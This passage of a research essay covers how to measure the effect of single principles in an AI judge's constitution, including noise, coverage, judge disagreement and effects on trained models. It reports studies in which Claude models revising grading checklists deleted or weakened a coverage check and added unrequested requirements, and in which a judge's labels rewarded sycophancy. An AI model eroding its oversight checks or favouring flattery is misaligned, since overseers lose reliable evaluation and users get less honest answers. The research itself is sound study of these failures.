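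More pairs improve the estimate faster than more runs on the same pairs. If the noise floor is 3%, random flips account for a little over a third of the variance in this example. Running both conditions five times would reduce the standard error from 1.25 to about 1.04, while using five times as many pairs would reduce it to 0.56 with the same number of calls. Ayyagari found something similar for model rankings. With Gemini as the judge, the limited number of prompts made six of nine neighbouring positions on Arena-Hard statistically indistinguishable, and adding the judge's own noise didn't change that count. Repeated runs are still useful when the researcher cares only about a fixed set of pairs, such as those whose labels a developer plans to train on.

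Testing 15 principles calls for wider intervals. Even if no principle had any effect, the largest of 15 independent estimates would typically be about 1.5 points from zero with a noise floor of 3%. The Bonferroni correction, which Lauziere and colleagues use when choosing terms for their regression, divides the usual 0.05 threshold by the number of tests. For 15 tests, the threshold is 0.0033, and the interval for the 4-point effect widens to between 0.3 and 7.7 points. The effect is still significant, since McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.002 for the 30-to-10 split.

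The result would not be significant if the researcher had also tested all 15 principles in isolation, since 30 tests lower the threshold to 0.0017. Testing all 105 pairs of principles for interactions would lower it to below 0.0005. If 8% of labels flip and the researcher runs 15 tests, 500 response pairs can establish an effect of about 3.7 points or more. Establishing a 1-point effect would take about 6,900 response pairs and 220,000 calls, and cost roughly $147 at the prices above.

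The correction limits false positives, but the largest estimate can still be too large, because a researcher who picks the principle with the biggest estimated effect is partly selecting for random error. Testing that principle again on 500 new pairs takes only 2,000 calls.

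## How scores change with the judge and the dataset

Even a precise estimate from 500 response pairs applies only to one judge's labels on those pairs. Replacing the judge can change a principle's score in three ways.

- **Reading.** One judge may take "answer directly" to mean a short answer, while another takes it to mean an answer that doesn't evade the question.
- **Weighing.** Suppose two judges each pick the cautious response on 70 pairs when given H alone and on 30 when given C alone. Given both principles, one judge picks it on 60 pairs and the other on 40. Adding C to H then lowers the payoff by 10 points with one judge and by 30 with the other.
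- **Starting preference.** The judge in the invented example picks the cautious response on 40 pairs when it has no principles. Another judge might pick it on 65 and still reach 70 when given H. H's isolation effect would be +5 instead of +30, although both judges have the same payoff with H in the prompt.

A researcher can partly separate these causes by comparing the two judges' answers to different prompts.

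| Possible difference | What to compare |
|---|---|
| Starting preference | Labels with no principles in the prompt |
| Reading | Votes on one principle at a time, with "not applicable" as an option |
| Weighing | Whole-list labels on pairs where both judges cast the same separate votes |

The separation is only partial, because a judge that is unsure what a principle requires may vote for the response it already prefers. AIMS's public dataset *Preference Dissection* can help with the no-principle comparison. It records the preferences of about 32 AI judges between two replies across 5,239 items, so a researcher could use it to choose judges with different starting preferences.

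No published study appears to have removed principles from a constitution one at a time and compared the effects across several judges. The best available evidence comes from votes on separate principles, checklist answers and comparisons of response attributes.

### Six models voting on the same principles

In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford and colleagues sampled ten of the principles proposed by each of six models. All six models then voted on all 60 principles, using test pairs from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. The researchers did this separately for the original and refined principles.

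| Votes compared | Agreed on whether the principle applied | Agreed on the favoured response, if both found it applicable |
|---|---|---|
| Different models, original principles | 82.8% | 72.2% |
| Different models, refined principles | 80.9% | 73.0% |
| One model run twice | 87.0% | 80.5% |

The paper's summary gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its detailed tables assign that figure to the refined ones.

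Much of the disagreement between models is noise, since a model often disagrees with itself. With the previous section's correction for random flips, the models' underlying votes on the original principles differ about 14% of the time, and their decisions on applicability about 6%. These figures are rough because the correction assumes that every comparison is equally noisy.

The weaker models account for a large part of the gap. GPT-4o, DeepSeek v3.1 Chat and Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with one another on the favoured response between 77.6% and 79.9% of the time, close to the 80.5% average for one model run twice. Every pairing with GPT-5.4-nano agreed between 65.4% and 67.1% of the time. The stronger models may agree with themselves more often than that 80.5% average, which would make the gap between them larger than it looks. Clifford and colleagues don't report self-agreement for each model,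 and the uncertainty on most pairings is 7 points or more.

If the sampled principles had roughly average coverage, the models agreed about applicability much better after refinement than before, once we allow for chance, even though raw agreement fell slightly. The original principles covered 17% of pairs on average. Two models that each marked a random 17% of pairs as applicable would agree about 72% of the time, mostly on pairs that neither marked. The refined principles covered 50% of pairs on average, and random marking at that rate would give only 50% agreement.

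The voting prompt may also have let the models' starting preferences affect their votes. It told models to be decisive, to answer "None" only if a principle truly couldn't apply, and to choose the response that fitted better overall when uncertain. When a principle was barely relevant, a model could therefore have voted for the response it already preferred. Some of the disagreement over which response a principle favours may come from these votes rather than from different interpretations of the principle.

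### Three models answering the same checks

Asgari and colleagues found far more agreement. They had Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 grade the same security reports with six versions of a checklist. The judges agreed on 97.0% to 98.1% of 4,806 check answers, and on 98.6% to 99.5% of the final verdicts.

In experiments with security reports, the share of correct reports that passed depended much more on the checks than on the judge. Between 95.8% and 100% of correct reports passed six hand-written checks, depending on the judge, while between 0% and 4.2% passed twelve model-written checks. The model-written checks often required content that the task didn't, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access.

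At least three differences between the studies could explain why the Claude judges agreed so much more often than Clifford and colleagues' models.

The checks were much more concrete than the original principles. One check asked whether the report identified a particular storage container as publicly exposed, while one of the principles favoured the response with "more specific and professional language". Concreteness seems to matter even when the models stay the same. Asgari and colleagues' three judges agreed about specific facts but differed widely when asked to rate reports from 1 to 5 on groundedness, completeness and actionability. With only 5s counting as a pass, Haiku passed 12.5% of the correct reports, Sonnet 56.2% and Opus 79.2%.

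*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a similar pattern across several languages. Judges agreed relatively well on observable features, such as whether a response refused a violent request, but poorly on cultural sensitivity. The effects of Anthropic's principles about not offending people from other cultures may therefore be especially hard to reproduce with another judge.

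Asgari and colleagues' judges also graded one report at a time, while Clifford and colleagues' models compared two responses. A judge grading two reports separately can answer Yes for both if they meet a check, but a model comparing them usually has to favour one. Two models can therefore disagree over a trivial difference that would not have changed either model's grades.

The third difference is that Asgari and colleagues used only Claude models, which they list as a limitation. *Autorubric* (2026) compared models from different companies, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, on 2,793 verdicts about research reports. These judges also applied separate criteria to single outputs, but they agreed only 78.5% of the time. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.532. The criteria and reports differed from those in the security task, so we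 can't attribute the whole drop to the change of company. Still, grading one output at a time is not enough to make judges agree.

Agreement between judges also depended on which outputs they scored. In *Autorubric*, the two judges agreed more on what poor reports lacked, with a kappa of 0.654 for reports from the clearly weakest of three research systems and 0.398 for reports from the best one.

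Raw agreement can also look high because one answer is much more common than the other. If two judges each answered Yes to 90% of checks at random, they would agree 82% of the time. The Claude judges' 97% agreement would still be well above that, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would make the comparison with other studies fairer.

The comparison between changing the checks and changing the judge is also less even than it looks. The researchers replaced a workable checklist with one that almost no correct report could pass, but replaced the judge only with another model from the same company. They also required reports to pass every check, which made the difference larger because one unreasonable check can fail every report. A drafter who rewords one principle out of twenty changes the standard much less, and could easily see a larger effect from changing the judge than from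 the rewording.

### How judges rank the qualities of a response

Judges can read two responses in much the same way and still choose different winners. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 21 language models and 50,013 response pairs from 17 public datasets. Each model chose the better response overall and, in separate calls, said which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, warmth and factual accuracy. The researchers asked each attribute question twice, swapping the order of the responses, and used only the answers that stayed the same. For most of the analysis, they left out two small models with severe position bias.

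When two judges chose different winners, their attribute answers still matched 85.9% of the time, counting only the 22% of possible attribute comparisons on which both judges gave a consistent answer. With a single response order, judges agreed on attributes 76.5% of the time and on winners 76.7%, so the apparent advantage of the attribute questions disappeared.

When judges chose different winners, they still agreed 91.5% of the time about which response was more harmful, but only 64.2% of the time about which was more factually accurate. Differences in how judges assess the responses may therefore matter more for a principle about accuracy than for one about harm.

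To estimate how judges weighed the attributes, Cao and colleagues used logistic regression, a method for predicting a choice between two options:

1. For each judge, code every attribute answer as +1 if it points to response A, −1 if it points to B, and 0 if it isn't consistent.
2. Find the 87 weights that best predict the judge's overall choices from these codes.
3. Compare the weights between judges, and between two halves of the same judge's data.

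The weights were highly reproducible within each judge, but the average correlation between judges was only 0.61. The researchers simulated judges with identical weights and found that estimation error alone would have lowered the correlation only to 0.94. When they used the judges' majority answer for each attribute in every judge's regression, the correlation was 0.58, so differences in the judges' answers alone can't explain why the weights differed. With these shared answers, for example, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

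A more direct test used cases where two judges both gave consistent answers on the same 20 or more attributes and agreed on all of them. The judges still chose different winners in 14.5% of these cases. Some of these disagreements may be noise, because each judge made its overall choice only once, with the responses in one order.

A judge's attribute answers and weights together predicted its choices with 82.2% accuracy. Replacing its attribute answers with another judge's reduced accuracy to 73.9%, while replacing its weights reduced it to 79.9%. Cao and colleagues warn that the two replacements are not changes of equal size, so the drops don't show whether reading or weighing matters more.

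Data from human raters suggest that how each rater reads the criteria can matter a great deal. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* used 2,707 comparisons that several people had scored on separate criteria. Replacing each rater's own scores with the average of other raters' scores increased disagreement about the direction of the preference from 0.6% to 28.8%. The same paper found that judges without a reasoning step tended to side with the majority of the criteria when criteria conflicted and the rubric didn't say how to resolve the conflict. With such a judge, a principle that agrees with several others could have a larger effect than its drafter intended.

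Cao and colleagues' main results describe judges without a constitution, and written principles might make the judges' weights more alike. In one experiment, they chose the six attributes that best predicted each dataset's reference labels, based on each judge's own attribute answers, and put them in the prompt as criteria. They then measured how closely the judge's weights matched the weights that best fitted those labels, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The score rose from 51 to 72 for Qwen3.5-27B but fell from 59 to 54 for the smaller Qwen3.5-4B, even though both judges agreed with the reference labels more often. The experiment shows that naming a criterion doesn't reliably give it the intended weight, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the judge because the two judges' criteria weren't identical.

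### Average effects and conditional effects

The dataset affects a principle's score mainly through coverage. A principle's average effect combines its effect on the pairs where it applies with any effect it has on the others:

average effect = coverage × effect where it applies + (1 − coverage) × effect elsewhere

A principle's conditional effect is its effect on the pairs where it applies. Suppose a clause about medical doses changes half the labels where it applies, always towards the more cautious response, and has no effect elsewhere. Its conditional effect is 50 points. If it applies to 20% of the pairs in a dataset, its average effect is 0.20 × 50, or 10 points. With the same clause and judge, the average effect falls to 0.5 points in a dataset where the clause applies to 1% of pairs.

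The conditional effect is also much harder to measure when coverage is low. With 500 pairs, 20% coverage gives 100 relevant pairs and a standard error of about 5 points. With 1% coverage, there are only five relevant pairs and the standard error is about 22 points. The clause would then change only two or three labels, far fewer than the 15 that would change by chance with a 3% noise floor.

Many of the original principles in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* had low coverage. The figures below are averages of the six models' results on each dataset.

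| Dataset | Test pairs | Mean coverage, original principles | Median coverage, original principles | Mean coverage, refined principles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 128 | 11.9% | 4.4% | 46.5% |
| Chatbot Arena | 400 | 16.4% | 5.3% | 54.3% |
| PRISM | 400 | 21.3% | 11.2% | 50.2% |

A few broad principles raise the means well above the medians. On AlpacaEval, a principle with median coverage applied to only about six of the 128 test pairs, too few to estimate its conditional effect.

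DeepSeek's original principles for AlpacaEval had a median accuracy of 100% on the training data, but their median coverage was only 0.4%, or about two pairs. On the test data, their average accuracy was 59.4%, and at least half of the 30 principles didn't apply to any pair. Many of them probably looked perfect in training because they matched one or two labels by luck.

Clifford and colleagues derived separate principles for each dataset, so the table doesn't show how the coverage of a single principle changes between datasets. A principle derived from one dataset will probably apply less often to another, especially if it is narrow, like the AlpacaEval principle about hashtags. Coverage also depends on the model. On AlpacaEval, the refined principles' average coverage ranged from 9% to 72% across the six models, each of which voted on principles it had proposed.

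Two datasets with equal coverage can still give different conditional effects, because a principle changes labels more easily on close pairs. Cao and colleagues counted a pair as contested if at least a third of the judges that chose a winner preferred the less popular response. They found that 7.7% of their pairs from RewardBench were contested, compared with 43.1% of those from IF-RewardBench, a test of instruction-following. A principle could therefore appear weak on RewardBench only because most of the choices there are easy.

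If a principle's effect is measured by agreement with reference labels, the dataset can determine whether that effect is positive or negative. Choosing the more verbose response matched the reference label 79% of the time on the Nectar dataset but 27% of the time on PPE Best-of-K. A principle favouring longer responses could therefore raise agreement on Nectar and lower it on PPE Best-of-K, even if it changed the judge's labels in the same way on both.

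A principle's effects on pairs where it doesn't apply matter most when the principle rarely applies. For example, a clause about medical doses might make a single-verdict judge slightly more cautious about everything. Raising the cautious share by one point on the 99% of pairs that aren't medical would add 0.99 points to the average effect, about twice the 0.5 points from the medical pairs. A researcher who tested only medical pairs would miss most of the clause's effect.

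### What to report

A study should report each principle's conditional effect, its coverage and the extent to which different judges rank the principles in the same order.

The conditional effect shows how strongly a principle influences the judge when it is relevant. A researcher can measure it for a rare principle by collecting relevant pairs. With 500 of them, the standard error in the medical example would fall to about 2.2 points. At 1% coverage, finding 500 would require screening about 50,000 ordinary pairs. Writing new prompts on the topic would take less work, but the resulting pairs might be easier or harder than real ones. The researcher should also test a random sample of pairs where the principle doesn't apply, to check whether it changes those labels too.

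Models often classify different pairs as relevant to a principle. If each judge selected its own pairs, a judge that included only obvious cases could appear to respond more strongly than one that also included marginal cases. The researcher should therefore use one list of relevant pairs for all judges and draw it up before seeing which labels change.

Coverage shows how much the average effect depends on the mix of prompts. A reader can estimate the effect on another dataset by putting that dataset's coverage into the formula, provided the relevant pairs are similarly close. For example, a clause with an average effect of 0.5 points might matter much more to a developer whose users often ask medical questions.

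Spearman's rank correlation measures how similar the order of the principles, from most to least influential, is between two judges. It ranges from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical orders. It ignores the size of the effects, so it would be 1 if three principles had effects of 1, 2 and 3 points with one judge and 10, 20 and 30 with another. The study should therefore also publish the size of each principle's effect with each judge.

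Noise lowers the correlation between judges' weights even when the judges have the same priorities. In Cao and colleagues' study, the average rank correlation between judges' weights was 0.46, but simulated judges with identical weights reached only 0.85. The comparison is much less informative on a small dataset. On JudgeBench, with 617 pairs, the ordinary correlation between different judges' weights was 0.11, but the correlation between weights from two halves of the same judge's data was only 0.23. A researcher can check for this problem by splitting the pairs in half and comparing the same judge's effects in each half. If the principles rank differently in the two halves, a low correlation between judges is weak evidence that their priorities differ.

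A principle with opposite effects on two judges also needs a separate mention, because an average over the judges would hide both effects.

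## Using the scores to edit a constitution

A principle's leave-one-out effect predicts how the judge's labels will change if a drafter deletes only that principle. It doesn't predict the result of deleting several low-scoring principles, merging principles or rewording them, so the drafter has to run the judge again after making any of these edits. The Shapley value doesn't directly predict the result of any of these edits, even a single deletion, but it can help the drafter choose which principles to examine first.

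A score also doesn't show whether an edit would be an improvement. Deleting C (answer directly) from the invented constitution raises the share of cautious choices from 64% to 72%, which is an improvement only if the drafters want more caution. To judge whether labels are right or wrong, they need something to compare them with, usually labels from people.

A high score is weak evidence that the judge checks for what the principle requires. *MetaRubric* (2026) tested this with 1,000 responses that had earned credit on a criterion. GPT-5.5 removed everything each response needed to meet its criterion and left the generic statements in place. GPT-4o-mini still credited 82.0% of the criteria it had credited before, and GPT-5.4-mini still credited 69.8%. Some edits may have left traces of the required content, but a principle can probably change many labels just by making the judge favour text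 that sounds relevant.

### One deletion at a time

Suppose the drafter deletes S, the near-duplicate of H, because its leave-one-out effect is only +4. The other scores then change.

| Principle | Leave-one-out effect, full constitution | Leave-one-out effect after deleting S |
|---|---|---|
| H | +4 | +30 |
| S | +4 | – |
| C | −8 | −10 |

H looked as dispensable as S, but with S deleted, H accounts for nearly all the judge's added caution. A drafter still using the scores in the first column might delete H too.

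The order of deletions can also matter. In the four-check example from Asgari and colleagues, checks B, C and D all catch the flawed output R3, and D also wrongly fails the correct output R4. If the drafter deletes B and C first, only D catches R3, so the drafter must either keep D and fail R4 or delete D and miss R3. Deleting D first avoids this choice because B and C still catch R3.

Recomputing the scores after each deletion is fairly cheap. With 15 principles, the first leave-one-out run takes 16 passes over the data. That run already includes the judge's labels for the shortened list, so the next round takes only 14 more. The first run and a recomputation after each of five deletions take 76 passes in total, or about $51 for 500 pairs at the earlier prices for a short prompt. Chance may have influenced each choice of deletion, so the drafter should also compare the final constitution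 with the original on new pairs.

That comparison should use the exact text the drafter plans to adopt. In *Dead text or binding clause?*, Zhu (2026) compared deleting a clause from a coding model's instructions with replacing it with neutral text of the same length. On ten clauses, the two methods agreed no better than chance. Ten clauses is a very small sample, but the result is a reason not to assume that a score obtained by replacing a principle with neutral text predicts the effect of deleting it.

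Duplicate principles may also be useful. Findeis and colleagues kept them in their generated constitutions, and the results suggested that repetition may reinforce a principle that conflicts with the judge's own preferences.

### Models that revise their own checklists

Drafters can also ask a model to edit the list. Asgari and colleagues tested this on checklists for security reports in 12 synthetic environments. They started from two sets of checklists, one that a person had written and one that a model had drafted and then revised after seeing 36 reports labelled as pass or fail. The model's set included a coverage check for whether the report mentioned every other real weakness in the system.

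Claude models revised each set for four rounds without seeing new labels. They were instructed to look for ambiguity, gaps, checks that another judge might misread and flaws that no check would catch. The researchers measured how many correct reports passed and how many "unplanned misses" the checklist caught. An unplanned miss is a report that omits a real weakness unknown to the checklist's author and revisers.

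| Reviser | Correct reports passed, hand-written start (97.2%) | Unplanned misses caught, label-taught start (100%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus, first run | 5.6% | 25.0% |
| Opus, second run | 11.1% | 8.3% |
| Haiku | 5.6% | 66.7% |
| Sonnet | 63.9% | 25.0% |
| Opus, fixed number of checks | 72.2% | 16.7% |
| Opus, deleting or merging only | 100% | 100% |

The models made the hand-written checklists too strict, mainly by requiring advice on how to fix each problem, which was not part of the task. In the label-taught checklists, they damaged the coverage check. Opus deleted it in nearly every environment and called it vague in one of its notes. Sonnet replaced the check's open question with a list of expected omissions. Haiku wrote the expected answer into the check in several environments.

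Across all twelve series of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only 2 had helped to fail a correct report. The second number is low partly because the original checklists had few false fails to remove. The hand-written set wrongly failed one correct report out of 36, and the label-taught set failed six. The revised checklists also kept some of the 78 unique catches. The researchers counted a check as deleted if no revised check had similar wording, but a differently worded check could still catch the same flaw. In the label-taught series, the revised checklists still caught every flaw that the researchers had planted. The fall in unplanned misses caught is therefore better evidence of harm than the number of deletions.

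In a separate experiment, tests written by the model didn't reveal that a checklist was too strict. The model wrote reports, each with an intended verdict, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of 72 verdicts in every round. But the checklist still passed only 5.6% of the real correct reports. A single revision using the 36 labelled reports raised the pass rate to between 80.6% and 83.3%.

The same kind of drift could look different in preference labels. A check that requires advice fails every report without it, whereas a pairwise judge would prefer the response that includes advice. If neither response included advice, the new requirement might not change the label, but over many pairs the labels could train an assistant to give unwanted advice.

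*Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) compared 339 constitutions using Gemini 1.5 Pro and found that automatic amending and merging could raise agreement with human judgements. The best constitution reached 84.3% agreement, compared with 58.6% for the model without one. That gap exaggerates the benefit, because the model without a constitution answered a more ambiguous question. The best constitution was also about 300,000 characters long, which would be expensive to include in every judge prompt.

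### Four rules for accepting a revision

Asgari and colleagues then tested four rules for deciding which revisions to accept.

- The regression test accepts or rejects a whole revision. On labelled reports from four environments, the numbers of correct reports passed and flawed reports caught may each fall by at most one, and the checklist must still catch every unplanned miss it caught before.
- The protection rule freezes every check that came from a person or from labelled examples. It also blocks a new check if it fails more than half of all reports in its environment.
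- The Shapley rule blocks the deletion of any check with a unique catch and the addition of any check with blame. It also blocks rewrites that lose a unique catch or wrongly fail another correct report.
- The combined rule applies both the protection rule and the Shapley rule.

They applied the rules to the ten series in which the models could do more than delete or merge checks and measured the results on the other eight environments.

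| Rule | What it protected | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression test | Rejected every revision in nine of ten series | In the tenth, correct reports passed fell from 95.8% to 70.8% |
| Protection rule | All unplanned misses stayed caught in the label-taught series | In one hand-written series, only 83.3% of correct reports passed |
| Shapley rule | 83.3% to 100% of correct reports passed in the hand-written series | Only 25% to 50% of unplanned misses stayed caught in the label-taught series |
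| Combined rule | All unplanned misses stayed caught, and 91.7% to 95.8% of correct reports passed in the hand-written series | In one label-taught series, correct reports passed fell from 75.0% to 58.3% |

The regression test did not catch the damaging revision because the revision changed no verdicts in the four test environments. The protection rule let through new checks that wrongly failed some correct reports but failed no more than half of all reports.

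The Shapley rule failed on the coverage check because each environment had only one labelled example of an unplanned miss. The researchers held out each report when deciding which checks to keep, so that its own label couldn't influence its verdict. With the unplanned miss held out, the coverage check had no unique catch, so the rule allowed the check to be deleted and the held-out report passed. In the storage environment, the coverage check had 1.20 credits, 1 from the unplanned miss and 0.20 from a report that four other checks also failed. Shared credit doesn't protect a check from deletion. Asgari and colleagues recommend at least two labelled examples of each rare flaw per environment, so that one remains when the other is held out.

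The combined rule kept the coverage check because the check had come from labelled examples. The rule's one failure was in a series where Sonnet had reworded the coverage check so heavily that the software treated the new version as an addition instead of an edit to a protected check. In each affected environment, the new version failed exactly one correct report. With that report held out, the new version had no blame, so the rule accepted it.

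Freezing checks can also block improvements. In one series on answers based on source texts, the Shapley rule alone raised the share of faithful answers that passed from 71.4% to 85.7% and caught more unfaithful ones. The combined rule changed neither figure. In one run of the storage example, the combined rule also expanded the list from six checks to 12, because it kept all the old checks and accepted six new ones.

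These experiments are small. The eight environments contained 24 correct reports and eight unplanned misses, so each correct report accounts for 4.2 percentage points. Most kinds of revision were tried only once. The judges and revisers were all Claude models, and other models might drift towards different standards.

The rules could be adapted for a judge that reads a whole constitution. A unique catch would then be a pair that the judge labels correctly with the principle and incorrectly without it, and blame would be counted when removing the principle corrects the label. A leave-one-out run on human-labelled pairs gives both counts, but the experiments covered only checklists that grade one output at a time.

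### Clauses that score zero

A clause for rare situations can easily score zero. If it applies to one comparison in 1,000, a random sample of 500 comparisons has a 61% chance of including none that are relevant. But in a training set as large as the one in the original Constitutional AI study, the clause would apply to about 180 comparisons.

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, ran into this problem when they turned Anthropic's constitution for Claude into 329 separately scored items. Many of the behaviours the items describe rarely or never occurred in their experiments, so they used only 89. The data gave little information about the other 240, so their exclusion isn't evidence that they are unnecessary.

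A clause can also score near zero because the model already behaves as the clause requires. *MedConstBench* (2026) compared medical-ethics answers from ten models with and without a constitution. Scores for beneficence, or acting for the patient's good, were already near their ceiling without a constitution and barely changed with one. Scores for autonomy and justice started lower and changed more. *MedConstBench* scored answers rather than preference labels, but a judge that already favours the patient's good could produce the same pattern. Few people would remove beneficence from a medical constitution for that reason.

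Zhu calls such clauses "redundant" and those that the model ignores "inert". Zhu's system tries to repair an inert clause by repeating it at the end of the prompt or rewriting it as a direct command. A drafter could try the same with a principle that the judge ignores.

Keeping a redundant clause helps if the judge is replaced, because the new judge might not apply the same standard without it. The clause also states a standard that would otherwise depend on the judge's training. Kundu and colleagues warned that a much shorter constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque model. But unused clauses make every prompt longer, and if the judge draws one principle at random for each pair, it will judge some pairs by an irrelevant clause instead of a useful one.

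### Clauses chosen by the public

When members of the public have chosen a clause, a low score may mean that the developer's adoption of it didn't change any labels. They could then ask whether the test included relevant pairs, whether another clause already had the same effect, or whether the developer reworded their proposal badly.

A developer can use the same score as a poor excuse to delete the clause. The developer usually chooses the judge, the response pairs and the other principles, and any of these can lower the score. If the developer wrote H and the public proposed S, the scores would give no reason to keep the developer's clause over the public's, since both are +4. A public clause also states a commitment that people can hold the developer to. If it has no effect, they may reasonably ask the developer to make it work.

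Public support for a clause may be weak. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people often endorse abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and that their answers can depend on wording. For example, "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" might receive different levels of support. An AI judge's preference labels can't show how firmly people support a clause. The paper suggests asking people about equivalent wordings to check whether their support is consistent.

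If a principle scores low, the developer could reasonably test it further by collecting more relevant pairs and trying a clearer wording. The public could then decide whether to delete it.

### From labels to the trained model

Developers edit a constitution mainly to change the assistant's behaviour, but a change in the labels may not produce the same change in behaviour. A brief search of preprints in October 2026 found no study that trained models with and without a single principle and compared the difference between the models with that principle's effect on labels. The available evidence is less direct and mixed.

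Gaebler and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that a small change in the reward can affect the trained model's behavior. They had three open models rank responses under Claude's constitution, then fitted a weight to each scored item to predict the rankings. After changing selected weights, they chose the highest-scoring response to each prompt and trained the models on those responses. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering it on liberal ones shifted the models' answers to the right, even on topics excluded from training. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. However, changing a weight is different from deleting a clause from a judge's prompt. They also selected from fixed sets of responses instead of using reinforcement learning, which might exploit flaws in the reward.

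They also found that including a clause in a constitution doesn't guarantee that a judge's labels will follow it. Claude's constitution discourages sycophancy, but the weight on sycophancy fitted to Gemma's rankings was positive, which means sycophantic responses tended to rank higher. The weight was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. Penalising sycophancy directly made all three trained models less sensitive to the user's stated opinion.

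More weight doesn't always have the intended effect. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026), rewards that emphasised one aspect of quality failed to improve it. With Qwen, every weighted reward improved pragmatic quality but reduced syntactic quality, whichever aspect it emphasised. One suggested reason is that the model's outputs may already have been too similar on the emphasised aspect to provide a useful training signal.

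Asgari and colleagues cite a study by Ding and colleagues in which rewording a rubric without changing its criteria shifted a judge's preferences by up to 27.9% in some domains. The shift carried over into the trained model.

*Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) comes closer to testing deletion, because it trained a model on medical questions with different groups of criteria. A broad set worked better than essential criteria alone, but including criteria about pitfalls made little difference. The results show how removing a whole group affects the trained model, but they don't isolate a single criterion or compare the effect with a change in labels.

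*C3AI* tested its trained models on individual principles, and the models trained on 58 and 15 principles both outperformed the baseline on safety principles that told them what to avoid. Yet when the judge applied principles alone, those that said what a response should do had matched human preferences better. Agreement with human labels therefore predicted poorly which principles the trained models would follow. Training used all the principles together, on conversations about harmlessness, so the choice of data may explain part of this mismatch. Bell and colleagues also trained a model on each of two constitutions, but they compared the constitutions as whole lists.

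Comparing models trained with and without a principle can mislead about that principle's effect. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (Bacchiani, 2026) proves this for reinforcement learning with formal rules. Suppose that satisfying a strict rule always satisfies a weaker one, and that the reward depends only on whether the model satisfies the rule it is trained on. Any behaviour that always satisfies the strict rule then earns the maximum reward under both. Two training runs, one with each rule, may therefore differ only because they happened to settle on different solutions. They may also produce the same behaviour even though the rule could affect training in other circumstances.

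The proof doesn't directly cover preference models, which give graded scores. Still, researchers experimenting on constitutions should train several models under each condition to compare the effect of a principle with ordinary variation between runs. They could also train some models with the principle reversed, because a response that satisfies the original will often violate the reversal.
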